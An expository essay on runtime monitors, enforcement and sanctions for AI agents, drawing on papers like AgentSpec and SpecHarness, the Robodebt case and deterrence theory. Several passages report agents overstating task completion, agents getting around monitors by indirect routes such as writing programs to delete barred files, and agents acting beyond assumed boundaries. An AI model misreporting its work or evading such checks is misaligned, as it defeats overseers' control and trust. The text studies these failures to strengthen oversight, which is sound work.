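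The rule would also stop an email that only confirmed a meeting time. The company probably wants to forbid revealing the file's contents, but a single history isn't enough to determine whether the agent has done so. An email reveals something about a salary if a different salary would have led the agent to write a different email, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. Rules about information flow therefore fall outside Schneider's class. Designers usually enforce a stricter rule about observable actions instead, and accept that it blocks some harmless messages.

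### Making a payment happen

Stopping a program is a poor way to enforce rules that require an action. Suppose a company owes a supplier $14,000 and the rule is that it must pay eventually. After 400 days without a payment, the company could still comply by paying tomorrow, so no finite history violates the rule. Computer scientists call such a rule a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it.

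The rule "pay within three days" is a safety property, because once the third day ends without a payment, nothing the company does later can satisfy it. A monitor can detect this breach but can't prevent it by stopping the purchasing agent. Stopping the agent before it pays guarantees the breach, since the deadline still passes, and stopping it after the deadline leaves the supplier unpaid.

In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker gave the monitor more ways to respond. An edit automaton intercepts each action that the program attempts and outputs a sequence of actions in its place. It can pass the action on unchanged, suppress it while the program continues, or insert actions that the program did not attempt.

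Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, show both responses in a small social network. One rule allows the application to use a person's data for marketing only with that person's consent. The monitor suppresses any attempt to do so without it. Another rule requires the application to delete a user's data within a minute of the user's request. The request puts the monitor into a waiting state until the application deletes the data. If time is about to run out, the monitor inserts the deletion itself.

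A monitor could enforce the three-day rule in the same way by paying the invoice on the last evening. It would need the amount, the payee and access to the company's account, and that access would make it a more attractive target than a monitor that can only block actions. There are also some actions a monitor cannot perform at all. Hublet and colleagues list in advance which events a monitor can cause and which it can suppress. In the social network, it can cause a deletion but not consent, which only the user can give. Likewise, a purchasing monitor could pay an approved invoice but could not supply the manager's approval.

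Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's edit automaton can also hold actions back. Suppose each shipment must have a matching payment, in either order. A shipment without a payment is not yet a final violation, so a monitor that can only stop the program must either stop it too early or risk an unpaid shipment. An edit automaton can hold the shipping instruction until the payment instruction appears, then release both. This works only if the program can continue without the result of the held action. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's price before it can choose between suppliers would be stuck if the monitor held back its price request.

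Researchers call a monitor *sound* if its output always complies with the rule, and *transparent* if it passes on a compliant history unchanged. They require transparency as well because a monitor that suppressed everything would break few prohibitions. Hublet and colleagues show that soundness over a completed history is too weak when a monitor inserts several actions in a row. If a rule permits two actions only as a pair, the system is in breach after the first, and a crash at that moment would leave it in breach. They prove that a monitor makes every possible system comply if and only if its output complies after each action.

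### Checking an AI agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, put a monitor into this loop in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. The monitor runs before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In simplified form, the company's approval rule would look like this:

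```
trigger  place_order
check    amount over 10,000 and no approval on file
enforce  ask the user
```

The other responses are to stop the agent (Schneider's response), to carry out an action chosen in advance (an insertion), and to tell the model that its plan breaks a rule so that it can make a new plan. The last is weaker because it returns the decision to the component that the rule was supposed to constrain.

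Users are meant to write the rules themselves, but for the main experiments Wang and colleagues wrote them by hand from descriptions of the hazards. They first gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program 422 times. Fifty-eight of these programs, all from two of the 25 categories, lacked the fault the instruction had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so roughly one alert in six was a false alarm.

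Rules for a household robot did better on the hazards. The robot completed as many as 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules, but none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios that had led to accidents, traffic violations or a stuck car, driving rules kept the car compliant every time. These are good results, but the rules were written for the kinds of hazard in the tests. For instance, the rule against pouring water on a laptop relies on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and somebody has to keep that list up to date.

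Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, about 96% of the interventions were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A company that let a model draft its rules from a few examples would still have to look for cases the draft left out.

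Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, places the check in front of the tools instead of inside the agent's loop. The software first rewrites a proposed action in a standard form, so that two requests for the same email are treated as identical even if their fields are ordered differently. It then computes a short fingerprint of the action, evaluates the action against the rules and the current state of the system, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. A permitted action receives a signed authorisation tied to its fingerprint. The tool rejects any action without a matching authorisation, and if the check itself fails, the action does not go ahead.

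The organisation that uses Faramesh chooses the rules. Because each decision depends on the system's state as well as on the action, the company could include the day's total for each supplier. The second of two $7,000 invoices from the same supplier on the same day would then need approval. This would catch split orders that a check on single orders misses, but only the kind of splitting that someone anticipated.

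Fatmi tested the software on a single workstation with simulated tools. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.6. All 200 simulated failures led to a refusal or a deferral. When 64 processes together submitted the same request a million times, the tool never carried it out twice. This protects against an agent repeating a request by mistake, but a company that wants two identical machines would presumably have to number the orders. Fatmi's design excludes any judgement about whether an action makes sense. It guarantees the same decision for the same action, rules and state, so a wrong decision would be repeated whenever those were the same.

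### Checking that the agent has finished

An agent can pass every check on its actions and still leave part of the job undone. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 87 tasks that required agents to use tools and produce files. The study extracted 509 requirements from the instructions that the agents could read, and seven current models met 80% to 86% of them. The share of tasks that the agents reported as complete was 29 to 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests.

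The SpecHarness system keeps a ledger of obligations. Each entry records the passage the obligation comes from, the evidence that would show it was fulfilled, and the program that checks this evidence. The agent can propose actions and ask to finish, but it cannot write to the ledger. The system accepts the work only when every mandatory obligation has a current passing result. If the task is to finish a report, this enforces the safety property that nobody treats the report as finished before it passes the checks, but it cannot ensure that the report gets finished.

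A check's result is current only while the thing it describes stays the same. In the purchasing office, a manager's approval of a $14,000 order should lapse if the buyer then raises the order to $19,000. Li and colleagues tested this in SpecHarness by making 248 changes to files, settings and other things that earlier checks depended on. SpecHarness cancelled every affected result and required a new check. When they removed this feature, it still accepted the outdated evidence in all 248 cases.

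A language model writes the obligations. Li and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it found 77 of 81 requirements in a separate set of tasks, more than any of six competitors did. An obligation becomes mandatory only if the instructions clearly state it, the system can observe the evidence, and an ordinary program can check that evidence with the same result each time. Ambiguous or subjective requirements remain advice to the agent.

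Across the seven models, the average share of tasks that passed the official tests rose from 61% to 73%, and the share that failed but was still accepted by the system fell from 33% to 13%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, Li and colleagues also compared SpecHarness with a version of AgentSpec that they had adapted to the same tasks. SpecHarness had a pass rate of 85% and AgentSpec 78%. The difference in wrongly accepted work was much larger, with 7% for SpecHarness and 24% for AgentSpec. One would expect this if checking actions and checking results are separate jobs.

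However, the comparison does not isolate the ledger's effect. Agents under SpecHarness learned which checks had failed and could repair their work, so some of the improvement may come from a second attempt with better feedback. They also used about 53% more text and 24% more time than agents without SpecHarness.

### Rules that need a judgement

A monitor can compare amounts, recipients and file names exactly. But many rules that people care about use words such as "fair", "reasonable" or "distressed", which don't correspond to any entry in a log. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, tried to enforce such rules on a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

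The monitor enforces nine rules with ordered exceptions. For example, if a patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages the patient instead. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks how the patient wants to continue. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The monitor receives conditions from the robot's sensors and inserts the required tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

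De Sanctis and colleagues tested 750 random combinations of conditions, and the monitor chose the expected response every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average. But they fed the conditions to the monitor directly, so the test didn't cover whether a robot can recognise that somebody is in pain. It also couldn't show that the expected responses were good ones. In the training rule, the system checks each exception only if the previous ones apply, so it checks for a physical problem only after it has encouraged the patient. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that the robot's other software should handle severe problems. A nurse might well have preferred a different order, but the four experts they interviewed about the rules were academics in computing-related fields.

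Designers make such rules enforceable by replacing the vague term with something observable. In the robot's rules, a room is "too warm" at 26 degrees Celsius or above. That is a reasonable substitute, but another rule allows different food for a patient who is "particularly distressed", and there is no similarly simple way to measure distress.

Purpose is similarly hard to observe. In Hublet and colleagues' test case, a social network, the monitor can detect when the application uses data for marketing because a programmer has labelled the advertising function "marketing". The label is reliable as long as the function does nothing else. An AI agent decides while running what to do with a customer's address, so there may be no function to label in advance.

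Fairness is also hard to check because, as with the rule about revealing salaries, a violation may not be visible in any single case. A purchasing agent might have a sound reason for each of ten rejected bids from small suppliers and still treat small suppliers unfairly. To find out, someone has to compare many decisions, or ask what the agent would have done with the same bid from a larger firm.

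A designer can use a language model to assess these matters, and its assessments may be good. But the monitor then enforces only the rule that the model's output must be favourable, which matches the intended rule only as often as the model is correct. The same is true when a person decides the case, except that the errors are the person's.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose checking each action against the permissions delegated to the agent, rules signed by its owner, and the website's or service's description of what the action does there. The strictest result applies. A refund within the agent's spending limit may therefore still go to a manager because the owner's rules require it. This helps when the owner can state the condition, for example that refunds need review in December. Combining the three checks doesn't make a rule that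 refunds should be "appropriate" any more precise.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

In 2022 an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of Australia's population from Optus, a telecommunications company. Optus had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface still reachable from the internet never called it. As Hublet and colleagues point out, such a breach can happen even when the rule is right and the component that applies it works perfectly. A rule about "access to customer records" refers to an abstract event. A programmer has to connect that event to every concrete action that counts as access, and at Optus, requests through the old interface were left out.

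Hublet and colleagues give developers a list of questions for auditing these connections, and show that some errors matter less than others. If a rule forbids using data without consent, a program may safely report too many uses, because the monitor will only block more than necessary. But the program must never report consent that the user did not give. They applied the list to the social network, an existing application with 435 lines of code, and needed about 90 more lines to connect the application to the monitor. They leave extending the method to large applications for future work.

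AI agents make the audit harder because they can often achieve the same result in several ways. An agent barred from deleting a file through one tool may be able to write a program that deletes it. Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness with 1,628 attempts to get around its checks. Every direct attempt failed, but 11 indirect ones succeeded. The researchers then stopped claiming that SpecHarness prevents violations through the affected routes. Only 110 of the 250 mandatory obligations in their tasks concerned actions that the system could reliably intercept. For the other 140, it let the agent act in an isolated workspace and checked the result afterwards.

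There is less evidence for other designs. Kaul and colleagues assume that every evaluation happens before the action goes out. Fatmi calls Faramesh's check "non-bypassable" and reports that tens of thousands of attempts to evade it all failed. He also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, where coverage is 100% minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid authorisation. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, but by that definition about seven attempts in 10,000 would have run unauthorised, which is hard to reconcile with a non-bypassable check.

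In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside boundaries that the testers had assumed were closed. An audit like Li and colleagues' covers only the tools an agent has on the day of the audit. When a company connects its purchasing agent to a new supplier's website, the agent gains another route for placing binding orders, and the approval rule doesn't cover that route until someone connects it to the monitor.

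## Establishing that a rule was broken

Even when every order passes through the monitor, an alarm does not establish that a rule was broken or who broke it. Suppose a $14,000 payment to a supplier goes out under a purchasing agent's login, and the system has no approval on file. The payment is an *event*, and the message warning the accounts department is an *alarm*. A finding of violation requires checking, for instance, whether the manager signed a paper form that nobody scanned. *Attribution* means deciding which agent was responsible. It is a separate step because another program may have used the purchasing agent's password.

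A programmer can easily merge all four into one instruction:

```
if amount over 10,000 and no approval on file:
    suspend the agent named in the record
```

This works as long as the approval file is complete and the name in the record is right. If either is wrong, nobody gets a chance to catch the error before the suspension.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government recovered supposed overpayments of social security through the Robodebt scheme. Justice Beach describes the method in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Department of Human Services took income figures from the tax office, spread each person's income evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly amount with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If they gave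 no explanation or an insufficient one, the department determined that they owed a debt. It then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Someone might draw benefits and earn nothing for the first half of a year, then find a job and earn A$26,000 by the end of it. Their true income would be zero in each of the first 13 fortnights and A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 in all 26, so 13 truthful reports of zero look false. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the royal commission into the scheme, explains that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

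The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Comparing the two income figures was a defensible way to decide whom to ask. Some people who answered the letters did owe money according to their own records, and the settlement pays them nothing. The scheme went wrong when the department treated an unexplained difference as proof. A party that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but here the recipient had to disprove it, which could mean finding payslips from a job that ended years earlier. In Boer and Sileno's terms, the department was taking money away but demanded proof of compliance, as a regime that gives rewards does.

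People could appeal, and they often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the department went on using it for everyone else. Lawyers at its partner department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. According to the royal commission's report, which Justice Beach quotes, averaging was left out of the proposal sent to the cabinet to avoid this problem.

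The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. A first settlement followed in 2021, and the government also agreed to court declarations that some of its decisions "were not validly made", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The department had already collected money on the basis of those decisions. The commission's documents later supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. That claim never went to trial because the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, in a settlement the court approved in June 2026. The settlement also covers people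 who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a wrongly asserted debt had materially contributed to the death.

### Drawing conclusions from an incomplete record

The mistake in averaging has an exact description in a model of monitoring from computer science. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the fact that a monitor seldom observes everything. Let r be the history that actually occurred, and m(r) the set of histories that the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor then has three possible answers:

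- violation, if every history in m(r) breaks the rule
- compliance, if every history in m(r) follows the rule
- "indifference", if m(r) contains histories of both kinds

A monitor is *correct* in this model if m(r) always includes the true history r. A correct monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, because if all the remaining histories break the rule, the true one does too. It may still miss violations. A yearly income of A$26,000 could come from steady earnings, which would mean the person underreported, or from half a year's work, which would mean every report was true. A correct monitor with only the yearly total would therefore return "indifference". Averaging kept only the steady history, which for many people meant discarding the true one.

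Bulling and colleagues show that two monitors can together identify every violation of a rule, even if each is useless alone. Suppose a company must pay each invoice exactly once, by bank transfer or by card. With a monitor that records only transfers, the company can never tell whether it complied. If the monitor records a transfer, there may also have been a card payment, and if it records none, the company may have paid by card. A monitor that records only card payments has the same problem. Combining the two leaves only the histories compatible with both observations, so the company can identify every double or missing payment. However, checking whether a given set of monitors is sufficient for a rule can be very slow in large systems, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and no generally fast method is known for problems in that class.

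If the missing information is too expensive to obtain, the institution can enforce a weaker rule instead. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) give the example of a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour and a camera that can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. For a car at 65, the camera returns "undefined". The authority can punish only drivers above 70, which lets some speeding drivers go but never punishes a lawful one. Alechina and colleagues prove that their method finds the weaker rule that misses the fewest violations without falsely accusing anyone. However, drivers who learn about the camera can drive at 70 without being punished. Alechina and colleagues also note that agents need to know which rules are in force to decide whether to comply, which is a problem for an institution that hides the weaker rule.

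Another approach is to infer what the monitor did not record. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* found in its evaluation that reconstructing unobserved actions significantly increased the number of violations and cases of compliance detected. Robodebt also reconstructed unobserved income. Such an inference is safe only if the known facts rule out the alternatives, and a system that fills gaps with the most typical value doesn't check whether they do.

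### What 1,094 alarms are worth

Many detectors look for suspicious patterns or ask a language model for an assessment, so they can't offer the guarantee of a correct monitor. Suppose AI agents perform 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. A detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 lawful actions. It raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

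In general, if p is the share of actions that are violations, s the share of violations that the detector catches, and f the share of lawful actions that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more violations, because lawful actions are so much more common. Even if the detector caught all 100 violations, still only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not. For an alarm to meet even that standard, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 lawful actions. For 95% of alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 20,000. A model's reported confidence of 95% isn't enough either, unless someone has checked how often such reports are correct when violations are this rare.

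Whether a consequence should follow automatically depends on its effects on both the 95 real violations and the 999 lawful actions. If B is the benefit of applying it to a real violation and H is the harm of applying it to a lawful action, the total benefit exceeds the total harm only if 95B is greater than 999H, so B has to be more than ten times H. Holding a payment for an hour can easily meet this condition, since the delay costs most suppliers nothing and may stop a theft. An automatic fine of $500 would take $47,500 from violators and $499,500 from principals whose agents had done nothing wrong. A permanent suspension does even worse unless the violations are catastrophic. Meeting the condition isn't enough to justify a punishment, because most people think it's wrong to punish someone without proof even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

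The company can therefore let software record the alarm, preserve the evidence, ask for an explanation and briefly hold an action that would be hard to undo. Courts can similarly freeze disputed money before deciding who owns it. The hold should expire automatically if nobody confirms it, so that a forgotten alarm does not become a penalty. Fines, long suspensions and public marks against an agent's reputation should wait for a finding that a rule was broken.

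Counting alarms instead of findings is especially unfair to busy agents. An agent that performs 1,000 lawful actions will set off about ten false alarms. A rule that suspends agents after three alarms would therefore suspend nearly every agent that busy, however honest, but not one that rarely acts.

A second check can remove most false alarms. If an independent detector with the same error rates examines the 1,094 flagged actions, it will flag about 90 of the violations and about ten of the lawful actions again, so about 90% of the remaining alarms will be correct. But requiring both detectors to flag an action raises the number of missed violations from about five to about ten. The calculation also assumes that the detectors' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if both use the same language model or read the same incomplete approval file.

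### From an alarm to a finding

Legal systems require several steps between an accusation and its consequences. Software can reproduce parts of every step, but each step still takes someone's time.

| Safeguard | What software can supply | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An immediate message with the rule, the action and the evidence | The principal has to read it and look for records |
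| Standard of proof | A check that prevents a finding until the required evidence is in the file | Someone has to collect evidence that the log lacks |
| Hearing | A shared case file, and a delay before any consequence takes effect | Someone has to read both sides and ask questions |
| Reasons | The rule and the recorded values that triggered it | The decision-maker has to explain any further judgment |
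| Appeal | A route to a different reviewer, with the consequence on hold | A second person repeats much of the work |

Reviewing all 1,094 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 182 hours, or more than four weeks for one full-time employee. A company would save more by reducing the false alarms than by dropping the review, though it will be tempted to drop it because a monitor can check an amount in milliseconds.

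Notice of an accusation has to reach a person who can contest it. An AI agent may acknowledge a message within a second without its principal ever hearing of it. The agent's own account of what happened is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. A record of the agent's inputs and actions, made at the time and stored where the agent can't change it, is more reliable.

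Delaying a consequence gives people time to object but doesn't supply the missing proof. Suppose fines take effect after 14 days unless someone objects, and half of the principals behind the 999 false alarms don't read the notice. About 500 fines will then be for lawful conduct. In Australia, the same default created debts for people who didn't respond. An appeal that corrects only the case under review can also leave other findings based on the same evidence in place. When a reviewer rejects a type of evidence, the company should stop relying on it until someone has investigated the problem, and reopen earlier cases that depended on it. Software could trace those cases well, since it can find every one that used the same check.

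The 2026 settlement of the Robodebt case gives an idea of the time and money that individual decisions take. People from whom the government recovered money based on averaging can usually take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without submitting any evidence. Those who want more can ask for an individual assessment, which may involve documents and an interview. The assessments are then reviewed for consistency, and people have 60 days to seek a reassessment. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. The court allowed up to A$60 million for running the process. It makes sense to pay someone A$1,750 on thin evidence because a mistaken payment does little harm, but that reasoning would not have justified taking the same sum from them.

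### Who supplies the evidence

The resources needed to gather evidence also affect which kind of rule is worth having. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2020), in *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem*, distinguish three positions in a digital market. A developer controls a program by writing its instructions, and a user guides a trading agent by giving it directives. The market's regulator is one step further away and can only influence which directives users choose to give. It can do this through monitoring and enforcement, which take people, expertise and attention.

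A supplier gets $100 for punctual work and $91 for late work whether the contract sets a price of $100 with a $9 penalty for lateness or a price of $91 with a $9 bonus for punctuality. The two arrangements differ in how much monitoring they need. When most people comply, a bonus system has to pay nearly everyone, whereas the perceived threat of punishment can work with only occasional checks. Rewards work better when the desired conduct is hard to specify or burdens only a few people.

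Sileno and colleagues give the example of a group of firms that wants its members to share information about cyber-attacks. Early on, attacks are rare and unfamiliar, and a victim may lose a competitive advantage by sharing its data. They recommend rewarding firms that share at that stage, and punishing those that don't once the attack is widespread and well understood, unless sharing has become so burdensome that most firms would refuse. Rewards also encourage victims to come forward with evidence that the group could hardly find by itself. But they may encourage other firms to invent attacks, so the group still has to tell real reports from fake ones.

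Competition authorities similarly waive fines in exchange for evidence. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. They suggest that a platform could likewise grant immunity to the first AI agent that reports a secret arrangement and hands over its logs. This would give each agent a reason to report before the others, but only if the agents have separate interests. Agents working for the same principal might gain nothing by reporting each other. The platform would also need a way to detect forged logs.

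A complaint procedure, like the one in the market for water rights, relies on victims to detect violations. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. In one of eight versions, an agent could pay a fee to file a complaint. An adjudicator checked the complaint against a public ledger, and agents that filed false complaints had to pay a fine. A different version coped best with disruptive agents. It had a neutral mediator that could carry out trades for agents that delegated them, which left fewer grounds for complaint.

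The simulation also makes adjudication unusually easy. An agent cheats by choosing an action called "defect", and the software records that choice with the agent's name, so the ledger shows what happened, that it broke a rule and who did it. A buyer's complaint that a machine arrived damaged is much harder to adjudicate, because the supplier may blame the carrier and the carrier may blame the packaging.

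### Finding the responsible agent

Attribution is difficult even with a complete log. If a company runs 20 copies of its purchasing agent under one password, the log shows that "the purchasing agent" placed an improper order but not which copy did it. Separate credentials solve that problem, but all 20 copies still share a model and a set of instructions. If the fault lies in the instructions, suspending one copy leaves 19 others with the same fault. The company has to find the running copy to stop an order in progress, and it has to find the cause to prevent another. The cause may be the model, the instructions, a tool or a message that an outsider planted. Which people have to pay for the damage is a separate question.

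Agents can also change identity. Idowu and colleagues give the case of a developer who responds to a sanction against "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed and a clean reputation. They see no accepted threshold at which a modified model becomes a new one. A platform could avoid the question by attaching the record to a verified principal, although a determined principal can set up another company. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) cites the possibility that agents leave and return under another name as a reason not to fund monitoring from fines. Its design instead uses usage fees to pay agents who monitor others. In some settings this leaves no incentive to break the rules, and in others the designers can make the probability of a violation as small as they like. The result assumes that agents respond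 to incentives as the theory predicts, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations with 1,000 or more agents.

Some violations do not originate with any one person or program. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs independently learned to keep prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being told to collude. Investigators of a human cartel can look for the person who proposed the deal, but in a case like this there may have been no deal, and it is extremely hard to trace the outcome to a particular part of a program or its training. If several firms use the same language model, their agents may also react alike to the same news, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of an agreement. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions without clear attribution may be arbitrary, or unfair to organisations that never programmed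 the behaviour.

Under a common test of responsibility, an agent caused a result if the result would not have happened without its action. Suppose agents share a budget of $10,000 and each places one order for $5,000. If three agents order, the total is $15,000, and removing any one order would have kept it within the budget, so by this test all three caused the overspending. If four agents order, the total is $20,000, and removing any one order still leaves it too high, so none of them did. Blaming whoever ordered last seems more sensible, but if the orders arrive within the same second, their sequence may depend only on the network.

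The company can avoid this puzzle by changing the rule so that every agent must reserve money from the shared budget before ordering. An agent that orders without a reservation has then broken the rule by itself, whatever the others do. This works because the software can keep a running total of the budget. Ten pricing programs that have drifted towards high prices have no such total to reserve from, and an investigator might find no step that any of them should have left out.

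## What can count as a sanction for a software agent

Suppose the company finds that one of its purchasing agents ordered goods without reserving money from the shared budget. It could take $500 from the agent's account, cap the agent's orders, switch it off, make its principal cover the overspending, or have the language model retrained. Papers on software agents call nearly all of these sanctions, but some can be imposed without finding a violation, and some don't depend on whether the agent prefers to avoid them.

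A *sanction* is a consequence that an institution imposes on an agent because it has found that the agent broke a norm. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* uses the word more broadly to include rewards for compliance. The narrower sense makes it easier to see what sanctions share with similar measures.

Paying a price buys permission, but paying a fine doesn't. If a company lets any agent exceed its budget for $500 a time, an agent that pays has done nothing wrong. If the budget is a limit and the $500 is a fine, the agent has still broken the rule after paying, and the company can respond more severely next time. People can easily confuse the two. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents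 now saw the extra time as something they could buy, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

A safety restriction responds to a risk. If researchers discover that forged invoices can trick a particular language model, a company may suspend every agent that runs on it, including agents that have never broken a rule. The company needs evidence of the danger but doesn't need to show that any of the agents did something wrong, and it should end the suspension when the fault is fixed. An institution may be tempted to call a punishment a safety measure to avoid having to prove wrongdoing, and a suspension that continues after the fault is fixed is probably a punishment.

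Compensation depends on the victim's loss, and a contract can require it when nobody has broken a rule, for example after a permitted cancellation. A training update changes the program itself, whereas a fine on an agent already in use leaves its language model unchanged. Developers can train a program by lowering a numerical reward whenever it does something unwanted, so that it gradually does this less. Idowu and colleagues list such reward penalties among the sanctions for AI agents. In one simulation they describe, pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell to almost nothing as the penalty rose. But the penalty applied without any finding that a program had colluded, and a program with a legitimate reason for a high price would have lost reward too. By the definition above, such a penalty is a training method rather than a sanction,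 however well it works.

### What a sanction is meant to achieve

Deterrence discourages violations by threatening a loss. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti describe it as the main use of sanctions in software institutions, assuming that the participants are people or programs able to reason about sanctions. They also want sanctions to compensate those harmed by a violation, protect the system by keeping offenders out, and bring it back from an undesirable state.

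Keeping offenders out is a form of *incapacitation*, which takes away the ability to repeat the offence and doesn't require the offender to reason about anything. The World Bank, for instance, barred the construction firm Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years for collusion and fraud. During those two years, the firm could not rig another World Bank tender, whatever its managers thought of the punishment.

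Restoration puts right what the violation disturbed. Compensation can be part of a sanction if the institution orders it because it found a violation, as when an agent's principal has to return an unapproved machine and pay for the transport. In public condemnation, the institution tells everyone concerned that the act was wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1965) argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* that condemnation distinguishes punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. A marketplace can publish its findings against software agents to show other participants that the rule is still in force. It's less clear that anyone can meaningfully condemn a program, and blaming the program could draw attention away from the people who set it up.

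These aims can conflict. A suspended agent can't earn the money to compensate its victim, and an agent that keeps working to pay its debt can offend again. The aims also differ in cost. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a fine costs society very little, because the money only changes hands, while a prison needs guards and buildings. Software can be incapacitated without either, and the main loss is the work that the agent would have done. That loss may be trivial if the principal has a spare agent, and very large if the agent schedules a hospital's operating theatres.

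### When a violation stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the usefulness of an amount of money to the offender. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, U(Y) is simply Y, and the right-hand side becomes:

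p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

If the offender would otherwise gain nothing, a violation has no expected net gain when the probability of a sanction (p) times the loss it imposes (f) is at least as large as the gain from the violation (Y).

Suppose an AI agent that sells machine parts can gain $1,000 by shipping a cheaper part than it promised, and the marketplace catches 10% of such cases. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the agent's loss when caught must be at least $10,000, since 10% of $10,000 is $1,000. That loss includes the $1,000 gain if the marketplace takes it back. Now suppose the agent's account holds $3,000 and the marketplace can't reach any other money. A $10,000 fine would then take only $3,000, and cheating would remain profitable unless the marketplace caught at least one in three cases.

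Mistaken findings weaken deterrence further, because an agent that complies may still be sanctioned. If q is the probability of sanctioning an agent that complied, the condition becomes (p − q)f ≥ Y. With a 1% chance of a mistaken sanction, the loss in the example has to rise from $10,000 to about $11,100. If agents that comply are as likely to lose the money as agents that don't, no fine can deter violations.

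Becker showed that halving the probability of conviction, p, and doubling the punishment, f, saves money on police and courts without changing the deterrent effect on offenders who care only about the average punishment. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to enormous punishments that almost nobody receives. A marketplace that caught only 1% of cheap parts would need a $100,000 fine, which an agent with $3,000 can't pay and which would ruin the principal of an honest agent after one mistaken finding. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders like taking risks.

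Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it can't pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm with only $3,000 loses the same amount whether it causes $10,000 or $10 million of damage, so it may take too little care to avoid the larger accident. Software makes this position easy to arrange. A principal could give each of 50 agents its own company and $3,000, and withdraw the profits every evening.

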